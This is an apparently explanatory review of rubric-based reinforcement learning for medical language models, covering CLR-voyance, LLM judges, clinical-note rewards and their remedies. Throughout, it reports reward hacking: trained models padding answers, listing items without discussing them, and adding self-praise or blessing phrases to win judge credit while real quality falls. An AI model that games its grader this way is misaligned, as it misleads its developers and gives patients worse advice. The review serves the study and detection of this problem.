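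In one example, a cardiology patient is already taking nitroglycerin, aspirin and clopidogrel, and the question is which test or procedure would help monitor for cardiac complications. The reference answer recommends an electrocardiogram and a blood test for troponin T, a sign of damage to the heart muscle. The supporting event is a troponin T result from the following morning.

In the second stage the judge writes the rubric. Each criterion is a statement that is either true or false of an answer, with a weight from −10 to +10. It belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. The judge may use the later record to decide what matters but must not mention it in the rubric, because the model being trained can't know about it. In a separate call, the judge then marks each criterion as met or not. The reward is

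$$r = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points}}\right)$$

where "clip" means that results below 0 count as 0 and results above 1 count as 1.

Suppose a patient on the antibiotic vancomycin has a rising creatinine, and the question is whether to change the dose. The table shows an invented rubric and four possible answers.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
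|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a lower dose or a longer interval | +10 | Met | Met | Met | – |
| Cites the rise in creatinine | +6 | Met | Met | Met | – |
| Recommends measuring the drug level before the next dose | +4 | Met | – | – | Met |
| Recommends ibuprofen for the patient's pain | −8 | – | – | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0.4** | **0** |

The positive points add up to 20. Answer C earns 16 points and loses 8 for the ibuprofen, which could harm the kidneys further, so its reward is 8/20. Answer D comes to −4/20, which counts as 0, so a second dangerous recommendation would not lower its reward. An answer that met all four criteria would earn 0.6 despite the ibuprofen, because points for good advice can partly make up for bad advice.

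### Group-relative policy optimisation

The training algorithm is *group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, eight in the case of the main model, and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then calculates each answer's *advantage*, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

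For the four vancomycin answers, the mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.38, so the advantages are about 1.17, 0.65, −0.39 and −1.43. Training makes the wording of A and B more likely and that of C and D less likely. Training also limits the size of each update and penalises drift from the original model.

Nagar and colleagues also give up to 2 points for formatting the reasoning and the answer correctly, while the rubric gives at most 1. Once every answer in a group is formatted correctly, these points no longer affect the advantages.

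Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences when the answers' scores are nearly equal. If seven answers score 0.90 and one scores 0.95, that one gets an advantage of about 2.6, more than twice that of answer A above. A single mistaken verdict on a minor criterion could produce that gap.

### Scores on the test cases

The table shows scores, in percent, on admissions held out from training. Qwen3-8B is the model from which CLR-voyance-8B was built.

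| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Completeness | Context | Communication | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLR-voyance-8B | 84.9 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 86.2 | 90.5 | 88.1 |
| GPT-5 | 77.8 | 69.7 | 59.6 | 82.1 | 93.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B after GRPO | 78.0 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 80.3 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 75.3 | 66.6 | 58.7 | 77.0 | 91.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitating the reference answers | 52.4 | 42.1 | 17.8 | 51.1 | 86.0 | 74.2 |

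CLR-voyance-8B leads GPT-5 by a wide margin on completeness and a smaller one on accuracy, but is slightly behind on communication. Its answers average about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5. Nagar and colleagues believe that the reward encourages the model to list clinical steps exhaustively. Longer answers can also be a form of reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning itself added less than 3 points. The other 7 came from *model merging*, in which the researchers kept about 15% of the changes that GRPO had made to the model's weights and added them to the original model. They suggest that merging restored some of the original model's vocabulary, such as the names of drugs and body parts. But the original model was less accurate than the GRPO version, and the merged model is more than 11 points more accurate than either, so the effect of merging is hard to explain.

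The reward did more for a weaker model, MedGemma-4B. GRPO raised its score from 27.0% to 63.4%, and merging barely changed the total. Imitating the reference answers had already raised it to 52.9%, largely by teaching the model the expected layout.

The scores by question type are harder to interpret. CLR-voyance-8B scored 66.9% on diagnosis, 72.4% on treatment, 75.0% on procedures and 78.2% on uncertainty. Its overall score of 84.9% is higher than all four, so it can't be their average. The paper must have calculated the overall score differently, but it doesn't explain why. The model's lead over GPT-5 is similar on both measures, averaging about 6 points across the four question types and 7 points overall.

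Results on other tests were modest. On HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based test of health conversations, training raised the 8B model's score from 0.364 to 0.415. On DDXPlus, a test of diagnosis, the 8B model rose from 43.5% to 48.5%, passing GPT-5's 46.2%. The test had only 200 questions, so that lead could easily be chance. The paper says that both model families improved on every benchmark, but its table shows the merged 4B model falling from 37.5% to 27.5% on DDXPlus.

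### Four physicians review the system

Two orthopaedic surgeons reviewed spine cases, and two family doctors reviewed obesity cases. They compared answers without knowing which model had written each one. They also edited rubrics and graded CLR-voyance's answers against the edited rubrics.

In 230 reviews of rubrics, covering 101 patients, the physicians rejected none of the questions, and they called only one irrelevant in 1,000 comparisons of answers. They also judged 89.1% of the criteria suitable, with surgeons accepting 83.1% and family doctors 94.0%. The family doctors rewrote no criteria, while one surgeon wrote all 30 of the new ones, many of which called for a physical examination first or for attention to recent surgery.

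The negative criteria did much worse, and the physicians kept only 27 of 71. One of the paper's examples, a rubric for a woman in labour, shows what can go wrong. The judge gave −5 points to the statement that the answer "mentions appropriate dosing or administration routes for each medication". CLR-voyance's answer did this and met all nine positive criteria, so it earned 65 of 70 points (0.93) instead of the full 70 it would have earned without the doses.

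The judge also agreed with the physicians less than the physicians agreed with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 compared with 0.70. Nagar and colleagues call 0.42 "substantial", but it is moderate on the scale they cite. Agreement was highest on accuracy, at 0.53, and lowest on communication, at 0.24. When the verdicts were combined into a score for each answer, the judge's score differed from the physicians' by 0.16 on average, and the correlation was 0.48. Errors of that size matter most if the judge consistently prefers a certain kind of answer.

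In blinded comparisons, the surgeons preferred CLR-voyance to GPT-5 85.6% of the time (95% interval 78% to 91%), but the family doctors preferred it only 48.0% of the time (95% interval 41% to 55%). Both groups preferred it to the untrained Qwen3-8B, the surgeons in 89.5% of comparisons and the family doctors in 62.7%.

The physicians' comments help explain the split. One surgeon valued long lists because "missing something is medical negligence". One family doctor wanted the answer first and thought ordering every possible test would waste resources. A single rubric score can't match both preferences, and the training reward seems closer to the surgeon's.

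It's also unclear how carefully the physicians read the answers. The surgeons' median times per case were 13 and 18 seconds, and the family doctors' were 35 and 55. An average answer from CLR-voyance and one from GPT-5 total about 1,900 words, which would take more than seven minutes to read. Unless the timer missed most of the reading, the physicians must have based many verdicts on a quick impression. The longer answer won 88.9% of the surgeons' decisive verdicts and 64.3% of the family doctors'. In the 24 comparisons with GPT-5 on which both surgeons agreed, CLR-voyance's answer was always longer and always won, so those cases don't show whether the surgeons preferred it for its length or its quality.

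The physicians could also see the later record and the reference answer, according to the description of the review website. They didn't know which model had written each answer, but knowing what had happened to the patient can introduce hindsight bias.

One family doctor reported 14 cases in which CLR-voyance described a 45-year-old man with a heart attack when the patient was someone else, such as a 74-year-old woman. Nagar and colleagues suspect that the original Qwen model had memorised the case. The physicians also found that the model often recommended new drugs without mentioning those the patient was already taking. The researchers propose adding criteria for drug interactions and a reward for keeping to the facts in the record.

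### Use in a hospital

A public hospital has used CLR-voyance for more than six months to draft the parts of notes that require reasoning, such as the assessment and plan. An earlier model, trained on the hospital network's own notes, learned their style but did badly on these sections. Doctors choose which sections the model drafts, and can accept or edit each draft before saving it. The 8-billion-parameter model is the largest that the hospital's own computers can run fast enough.

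Nagar and colleagues report that the system has processed 1.03 trillion tokens and drafts thousands of notes a day. These figures show that the system is practical and still in use at the hospital. They don't report how often doctors edited or rejected the drafts, how many errors the doctors missed, or whether patients did better. Accepted drafts also become part of the medical record, where they can influence later scores.

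### One judge for training and testing

Qwen3-32B wrote the questions and rubrics, graded the answers during training, and graded the final test. A model trained on those grades should have an advantage on the test over GPT-5, which was not trained on them, even if the model has learned only which answers Qwen3-32B tends to score highly.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) makes the same point about its own training rubric, whose score is "guaranteed to rise". Its researchers therefore had two other judges, one of them from a different model family, rate the answers without the rubric. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a study of language models that act as caregivers, uses one judge and set of rubrics for training and a different judge and set for testing.

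Changing the judge can change the result considerably. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small model on medical and scientific rubrics with five different judges, and the final scores varied substantially. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used the same reward formula as CLR-voyance to train a model for medical consultations. The model's score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The score on the physicians' criteria also fell, but by less, when the judge came from the same family as the training judge.

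In its defence, *CLR-voyance* reports that clinicians checked the rubrics and verdicts and preferred the trained model's answers overall, and that the model improved on outside tests. It also found that GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians no better than Qwen3-32B did. *QUBRIC* (2026) offers some support from outside medicine, since its 32-billion-parameter judge trained models about as well as one with 235 billion. These findings make Qwen3-32B a reasonable judge, but they don't justify using it for both training and testing. Regrading the test answers with an unrelated model would have been a fairly easy check.

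In a small test of this kind within the preference study, Nagar and colleagues asked five language models to choose between pairs of answers without a rubric. Where both surgeons had preferred CLR-voyance to GPT-5, Qwen3-32B agreed with them only 9% of the time. Qwen3-32B is also the judge that gives CLR-voyance higher scores with a rubric, so without one it usually reversed that preference, at least in these twenty or so spine cases. The surgeons agreed with the rubric, which counts in its favour, but the result also shows how much CLR-voyance's lead depends on what the rubric rewards.

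### What the later record can prove

The paper describes its rubrics as anchored in "true causal outcomes", but the later record mostly shows what the team did next. The troponin result in the cardiology example shows that someone ordered the test, but not that the patient needed it or benefited from it. In another example, the reference answer recommends a focused assessment, targeted tests and monitoring for a patient in the emergency department, but the only supporting event listed is the patient's discharge.

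Nagar and colleagues argue that almost any plausible clinical action looks reasonable, and that the care a patient went on to receive is the only ground truth available for that patient. They exclude patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, which is meant to keep harmful care out of the reference answers.

The filter removes some harmful care, but it only weakly separates good decisions from bad ones. Suppose 100 patients receive an unnecessary antibiotic and 90 of them do well, while 100 similar patients don't receive it and 95 do well. After the filter, 90 reference answers recommend the antibiotic and 95 don't, so the share recommending it falls only from 50% to 49%. Because every remaining patient did well, the data contain no bad outcomes that could show the antibiotic was the worse choice. CN-PR's scores at least distinguish patients who recovered from patients who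 died.

MIMIC-IV also can't fully support a two-year filter. Its death dates stop a year after the last discharge, so someone who died 18 months after going home would count as a success. So would someone who went to a different hospital the following week. But the filter would exclude a cancer patient who came back for planned chemotherapy, and many people with chronic heart or lung disease. The training cases therefore underrepresent patients with complicated illnesses, for whom doctors may most want advice.

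The need for a supporting event probably also favours action. A scan appears in the record if the team orders it, but a correct decision not to order one may leave no entry. The judge can write questions about watchful waiting, but answers that recommend doing something will be easier to support.

The rubrics also reward much more than the team's next step. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to imitate the reference answers, its completeness score fell to 17.8%. They explain that each reference answer usually names one action, while the rubric gives points for many others. (Some of the trained model's replies also lacked a final answer.) Most of the completeness points must therefore come from the judge's general standard for a thorough answer. That standard may be sound, but a good patient outcome doesn't verify it.

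### Colon cancer: a partly verifiable reward

*Reinforcement Learning in Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues, 2026) also compares a model's advice with what doctors did, but it regards the documented treatment as only one defensible choice among several. Its data come from 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, including 142 held out for testing.

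The model starts with a one-line description of the patient. It has five turns to request facts, such as the stage of the cancer or the result of a genetic test, and then recommend a first treatment. A fixed search program answers each request with the closest matching entry in the patient's record. If the record doesn't contain the requested fact, the program still returns the closest entry, which may be about something else.

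| Part of the reward | Who or what decides | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format | Fixed rule | −0.2 for any error |
| Recommendation within five turns | Fixed rule | −0.4 if missing |
| Gathering information | GPT-5.2 | 0 to 5 |
| Choice of treatment | GPT-5.2, using the documented treatment | 0 to 5 |
| Reasoning | GPT-5.2, using the documented reasons | 0 to 5 |

The three scores from GPT-5.2 are added and divided by 15 before the penalties apply. A model with scores of 3, 4 and 3 would get 0.67, or 0.47 if it also made a formatting error.

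Only the two penalties are fully verifiable. The choice of treatment is the next most verifiable, since the judge can compare the recommended drugs with those in the notes, but it must still decide whether a different combination is equivalent. Whether the model asked for enough information or reasoned well is largely a matter of judgment. GPT-5.2 also extracted the documented treatment from the notes and built the patient records, so an error at that stage could affect both the case and its grade. CLR-voyance stresses that there may be several good treatments, but the judge's instructions call the documented one "Ground Truth" and reserve the top score for an exact match.

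Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO and with a variant called GDPO. GRPO adds the parts of the reward together before comparing answers, so an answer with excellent information gathering and a poor treatment can get the same total as one with the opposite strengths. GDPO compares the answers on each part first and then adds up the resulting advantages. On the test patients, the average reward rose from 0.339 for the untrained model to 0.571 with GRPO and 0.609 with GDPO, though the researchers ran each method only once.

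GPT-5.2 scored 0.512 when it took the test itself. Most of its deficit came from the fixed rules, because it made no recommendation in 17% of its attempts. Those attempts lost 0.4 each and should also have scored 0 for treatment. If GPT-5.2 had finished as often as the GDPO model, and its treatment choices had been as good as in the attempts it did finish, it would have scored about 0.61 as well. The trained model had learned to reach a decision within five turns, which is useful in this test but doesn't show that it knows more about cancer treatment.

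Four oncologists worked through 34 of the test cases under the same rules. They scored 0.573, compared with 0.600 for the GDPO model on the same cases. For choice of treatment, they averaged 2.9 out of 5 and the model averaged 3.4. The oncologists may have lost some points because of gaps in the reconstructed records, and others because they reasonably disagreed with the doctor who treated the patient. The model had trained on 665 of the hospital's documented cases, so it may simply have become better at predicting that hospital's choices. Every patient in the data had received chemotherapy, so the model had no examples in which the documented decision was to withhold it.

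## Training a model to write for an LLM judge

If a judge gives too much credit for a certain kind of sentence, training on its grades will make such sentences more common, even if they were rare when researchers first checked the judge. The judge's score and the real quality of the text may rise together for a while, until the score keeps rising but the quality does not. Researchers call training past that point *over-optimisation*.

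Clinical notes are a fairly favourable case for this kind of training, because a grader can compare a note with the conversation it describes.

### A reward model trained on planted errors

*Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a *reward model*, a model trained to output a score, for notes that a language model writes from doctor-patient conversations. The reward model scores only the assessment and plan, which contain most of the clinical reasoning. It gives each sentence a probability of being correct and multiplies the probabilities, so one bad sentence can greatly lower a note's score.

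Having physicians label each sentence would have been very expensive, so the researchers planted errors in notes that Gemini Pro 1.0 had written in a format recommended by internists, and treated the originals as correct. Gemini Pro 1.5 wrote faulty versions of some sentences, for example by changing "left" to "right", adding a symptom that nobody had mentioned, or making a clear instruction vague. The researchers also deleted some sentences and whole problems. Labelling was easy because the researchers knew where every error was.

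The reward model picked the correct note over its corrupted versions in 79 of 80 test conversations (98.8%). It did much worse when it had to pick the note that physicians had preferred out of three, getting 45 of 80 right (56.2%). Guessing would get about 27, and Gemini Pro 1.5 got 40. The five-case lead over Gemini could easily be chance, and the researchers reported the version of their model that had done best on these same 80 cases, which makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

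The gap between 98.8% on planted errors and 56.2% on physician preference shows that accurate labels can still measure something much narrower than quality. Corrupted notes in the training data averaged nearly five errors each, and the researchers corrupted the test notes in the same way, so they were fairly easy to tell apart from correct notes. The three notes in the preference test were all ordinary attempts by one model, and physicians probably chose between them partly for reasons the planted errors didn't cover. Progress on one test did not guarantee progress on the other, since one version of the reward model scored 97.5% on planted errors and 43.8% on preference, while another scored 91.2% and 55.0%.

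Wang and colleagues also had different versions of the reward model choose the best of 2,000 notes for each of 40 conversations. Physicians, all of them internists, tended to prefer the notes chosen by versions that had done better on either test, and the preference test seemed to matter more. Obstetricians and emergency doctors, when asked, often disagreed with the internists about how long a note should be and whether it was for colleagues or patients. A reward that matched the internists' preferences perfectly would still be wrong for many notes in other specialties.

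The researchers used their reward model only to choose among finished notes. They warn that anyone deploying it should first look for overlooked errors and reward hacking on a large scale.

### Rewarding a note claim by claim

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, trained the model that writes the notes. GPT-4o first breaks each conversation into short factual claims, such as that the patient takes a certain drug every morning, and later does the same for each note the model writes. It then checks the claims in both directions. *Recall* is the share of the conversation's claims that the note supports, and *precision* is the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports. The reward combines them into an F1 score, multiplied by 10:

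$$\text{reward} = 10 \times \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a conversation contains 20 claims and the note covers 13 of them, for a recall of 0.65. The note contains 16 claims, and the conversation supports 14 of them, for a precision of 0.875. The reward is then 7.46. Inventing an examination finding would lower precision, and leaving out an allergy would lower recall.

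The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 800 conversations with GRPO, comparing three notes for each conversation. On held-out conversations, precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899, recall from 0.646 to 0.692, and F1 from 0.732 to 0.782. On a separate collection of conversations, F1 rose from 0.753 to 0.788. A variant that gave no reward to notes with an F1 below 0.6 did about as well after two passes through the data instead of three.

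These figures show that the training worked, but they use the same measure as the reward. A comparison by GPT-5 is more informative because GPT-5 had no part in the training, though neither test involved clinicians. GPT-5 preferred the trained model's notes more often for completeness and brevity, and counted fewer omissions and unsupported statements in them. It preferred each model's notes about equally often for factuality, although the paper's abstract reports a preference for the trained model on that criterion too.

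The reward depends on GPT-4o's judgments of what counts as a claim and whether the text supports it, although Jhaveri and colleagues call the reward deterministic. The formula gives every claim the same weight, so missing a penicillin allergy lowers the reward no more than missing a mild headache last month. If the writer in the example above added eight trivial claims that the conversation supports, precision would rise to 0.917 and the reward to 7.61, even if the note covered no more of the 20 original claims. A correct diagnosis that the doctor never said aloud might count as unsupported. GPT-5's judgment of brevity suggests that padding did not become a problem here, but training was short.

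### When the judge's score stops meaning improvement

Open-ended medical questions usually have no transcript to check answers against, so the judge must rely on a rubric and its own knowledge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when that judge makes mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in one run, and GPT-OSS-120B, the model that scores summaries for CN-PR, graded them in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded test answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

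On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is closely related to CLR-voyance's judge, agreed on only 61.9%, and in nearly all its errors it gave credit that the panel refused. The researchers did not test CLR-voyance's own judge, Qwen3-32B.

In the GPT-4o-mini run, the judge's score kept rising almost to the end, at step 475, but the panel's score peaked around step 250. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly marked as met. All three panel members rejected 39% of these new credits at the first check and 65% by the end. GPT-4o-mini's 82.9% agreement with the panel therefore poorly predicted how it would grade answers from a model trained on its scores. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel rejected between 15% and 21% of new credits, and the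 rate did not climb.

HealthBench scores, which GPT-4.1 assigned, followed a similar pattern. In the GPT-4o-mini run, they peaked at 29.3% at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. In the GPT-OSS-120B run, they reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed near that level.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made the same kinds of mistake. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, inferred points that an answer never stated, or accepted answers that were only on the right topic. For example, if a criterion required a drug's dose and its daily maximum, the judge might pass an answer that gave only the dose.

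The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of answers graded by medical experts, its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Some of the panel's disagreements with GPT-OSS-120B may therefore be the panel's errors. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it agreed less with the experts and the HealthBench scores also fell.

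### Higher scores for worse answers

A better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. For the GPT-OSS-120B run, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it was not. On scales from 1 to 7, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers were 2.8 times as long as before, and answers also got longer in CLR-voyance.

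About 90% of the weight in these rubrics was on criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria for being correct or leaving something out. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for correctness and omission fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that rubrics written by language models rewarded unsupported answers on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics, though the rate also varied widely with the checker.

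*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to adding up points. Training with Doubao-mini as the judge more than halved the model's score on the physicians' criteria, as graded by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the researchers repeated the training and tested the model along the way, the score dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps, then more slowly to 23.8.

Researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and had them regraded. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test made almost no difference. A model that skips a difficult decision can therefore more than recover the lost points by naming relevant items without discussing them. One trained model answered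 "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in the text.

The edits support both explanations. The rubric had a gap because it had no criterion against the unnecessary test, and the missing recommendation lowered the score so little because other points could outweigh it.

### A judge with a known bias

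In ordinary training, researchers rarely know which of a judge's preferences the model is exploiting. A judge may have several at once, including a preference for model-written text. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known preference. They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench questions with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, and a second judge added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature. They used the first judge's score, without the bonus, as the check during training.

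The table shows when the model began to exploit each feature and what it scored on HealthBench after training. The researchers considered exploitation to have begun once the bonus had caused a clear gap between the two scores and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Exploitation began at step | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 42.8 |
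| Trained without a bonus | – | 47.4 |
| Phrases of blessing | 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | 91 | 44.4 |
| Praise for its own answer | 460 | 36.1 |

After the model began exploiting a bonus, its reward with the bonus kept rising, while its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. Bonuses for two of the features wiped out most of the improvement the model would have gained from training, and the bonus for self-praise left it worse than before training. A fourth bonus, for a particular layout, had no effect because the model never started using that layout.

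The model was slowest to find self-praise, the feature that went with poor answers. Early in training, self-praise was more common in bad answers than in good ones, so learning to answer well worked against it, whereas phrases of blessing were about equally common in both. Short trials are therefore risky, since a trial of 300 steps would have missed self-praise, the most harmful of the three biases. The exact timing is a poor guide to ordinary training, though, because a real judge's biases are probably weaker than a bonus of 0.5 and mixed together.

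### Checking with other judges

A judge that takes no part in training can reveal reward hacking, particularly if it comes from a different model family. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a judge from the training judge's family. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, the related judge passed answers that DeepSeek failed, and this rose to nearly half after training. DeepSeek's agreement with physicians on such criteria was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but it did worse on complex answers. Independent judges can also contradict each other, as they did about the paper's proposed remedy. If researchers use an independent judge to choose among many versions of a model, they start to optimise for that judge too.

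Mahmoud and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop training without another judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write ten answers to each question, and compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubrics require. When it stops shrinking, further training is probably not helping. In every run, this happened within 100 steps of the panel's peak.

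Stopping at the signal helped only slightly. For three sizes of model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it led to scores at most 0.13% below the panel's best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when training stopped at the training judge's highest score. The method also can't detect what the rubrics leave out, because it tracks the panel's score, which comes from the same rubrics.

Wang, Hao and colleagues instead had an AI agent read the training logs and compare early answers with late ones. The agent had no access to the score that excluded the bonus, but it identified when exploitation began to within seven steps in all three HealthBench runs. Simpler monitors that looked at each step separately missed the exploitation in all three. The agent only detects the exploitation, so researchers still have to change the reward.

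### Changing how the points add up

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric, which groups a rubric's criteria and gives points for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a rubric for answers about a feverish baby has eight criteria worth 5 points each, three on urgency and five on home care. One answer meets all three criteria on urgency and no others, for 15 of 40 points. Another leaves out when to see a doctor but meets the other two criteria on urgency and three on home care, for 25 points. With grouping, the first answer keeps its 15 points and the second gets none. ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description of a good answer, with a condition that makes the answer fail, such as delaying urgent care.

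| Reward | Score on physicians' criteria | Score on the usual kind of rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Points added up, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

ProRubric and a single overall grade from the judge each recover a little over a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Shorter answers barely help, so length alone does not explain the drop. Every reward in the table leaves the model well below where it started. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

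The method that scored highest on the physicians' criteria, at 66.3, used no reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same model to imitate an existing set of answers, each the best of six according to a rubric. It also scored about as high as ProRubric on the usual kind of rubric. Some of the improvement may come from the model that wrote those answers, and imitation lowered the trained model's score on a medical exam from 65.2% to 59.5%. Still, the result suggests that a flawed rubric can be useful for choosing among existing answers even when it is a poor target for repeated training.

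### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward called FORK, which extends the idea behind claim-based rewards to medical advice. FORK uses the rubric to measure recall. For precision, the judge splits the answer into sentences and calculates the share that are both factually correct and needed to meet the rubric. Sentences that make the same point split the credit for it, so repetition lowers the score.

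The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge, and GPT-5.4 graded the results. They also tested several simpler remedies. The last column shows how often GPT-5.4, given no rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Length compared with untrained | Preferred to untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 22.6 | 46.6 | 1.0 | – |
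| Standard rubric | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Rubrics revised during training | 38.7 | 26.8 | 3.6 | 10.6 |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| More weight on things to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 3.7 | 8.5 |
| Overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 1.5 | 65.4 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 1.5 | 68.0 |

Revising the rubrics helped only slightly. At each step, a model compared new answers with the untrained model's and added criteria for the differences it found, yet GPT-5.4 still preferred the untrained model's answers most of the time. Adding explicit criteria for necessity and correctness did no better, presumably because they were only two items in a long list. FORK gave up about 3 points of recall compared with the standard rubric and more than doubled precision. (The paper's abstract says that FORK raised the preference rate from 10.6%, but that figure belongs to the revised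 rubrics. The standard rubric's was 3.1%.)

A reward based on an overall preference reached 65.4%, close to FORK. The judge compared each new answer with one from the untrained model, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together. Like the overall grade in the ProRubric experiments, this reward does not give separate credit for every mention.

These are the most encouraging results for any of the remedies, but the test somewhat favours FORK. GPT-5.4's instructions for comparing answers emphasised false claims and padding, which FORK penalises. FORK also did well with a second set of instructions, but a language model made that comparison too, and it is still unknown whether physicians would agree. The check for factual correctness also depends on what the judge knows, whereas Jhaveri and colleagues could check each claim against a conversation.

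### A dosing policy cannot rewrite the notes

A sepsis treatment policy like CN-PR's can't learn to write for the judge, because the judge scores summaries that doctors finished before training began. The policy can still over-optimise the reward function fitted to the judge's scores.

The function is likely to be least accurate where there are few records. Suppose two doses are equally good for a certain kind of patient, and the correct reward for both is 0.20. Doctors gave the first dose thousands of times, and the network's estimate is 0.21. They gave the second only 12 times, most of those patients happened to recover well, and the estimate is 0.45. If nothing else differs, an algorithm that maximizes return will choose the second dose, and the mistake will go uncorrected because no new patients receive that dose during training.

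The algorithm also takes future rewards into account, so it can favour doses that seem to lead to states with overestimated rewards. An excess of 0.2 matters little in one step, but if the patient is predicted to stay in such states for ten steps, it adds about 1.9 to the return at a discount factor of 0.99. CN-PR compresses each reward, which limits a single error but does not prevent errors from adding up.

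Conservative Q-learning penalizes rare doses, which gives some protection, but much less when the reward is wrong about a common dose. This can happen, for example, because doctors often give a drug to patients who are already deteriorating.

A fixed set of records therefore gives a dosing policy fewer ways to exploit errors than a writing model has, but it also makes exploitation harder to detect. Researchers can give a writing model's new answers to another judge or to a physician, but when a dosing policy recommends a dose the patient didn't receive, they have no summary of the resulting hospital stay to score. They can instead count how often doctors gave that dose to similar patients, and train several reward networks from different random starting points to see whether they agree about the dose. If the networks disagree most about the doses that the policy recommends, the policy is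 probably exploiting errors. Agreement is weaker evidence that it isn't, since all the networks learn from the same scores.

If a hospital used the policy to treat patients and then retrained it on their records, the summaries would no longer be independent of the policy. If the hospital also drafted its summaries with a language model trained to score well with an LLM judge, the next set of treatment scores would be based on text already adapted to a judge.

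## How far LLM judges agree with clinicians: the PDSQI-9 and Essen studies

Before training a model on an LLM judge's scores, researchers need to know how often the judge is wrong and whether its errors are biased in one direction. Two studies that compared LLM judges with clinicians reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a Wisconsin study, found that a judge graded summaries of patient records about as reliably as physicians did. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), a study at a university hospital in Essen, Germany, concluded that judges cannot safely replace experts. Both studies assessed the quality of text and did not measure patient outcomes.

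### Grading record summaries in Wisconsin

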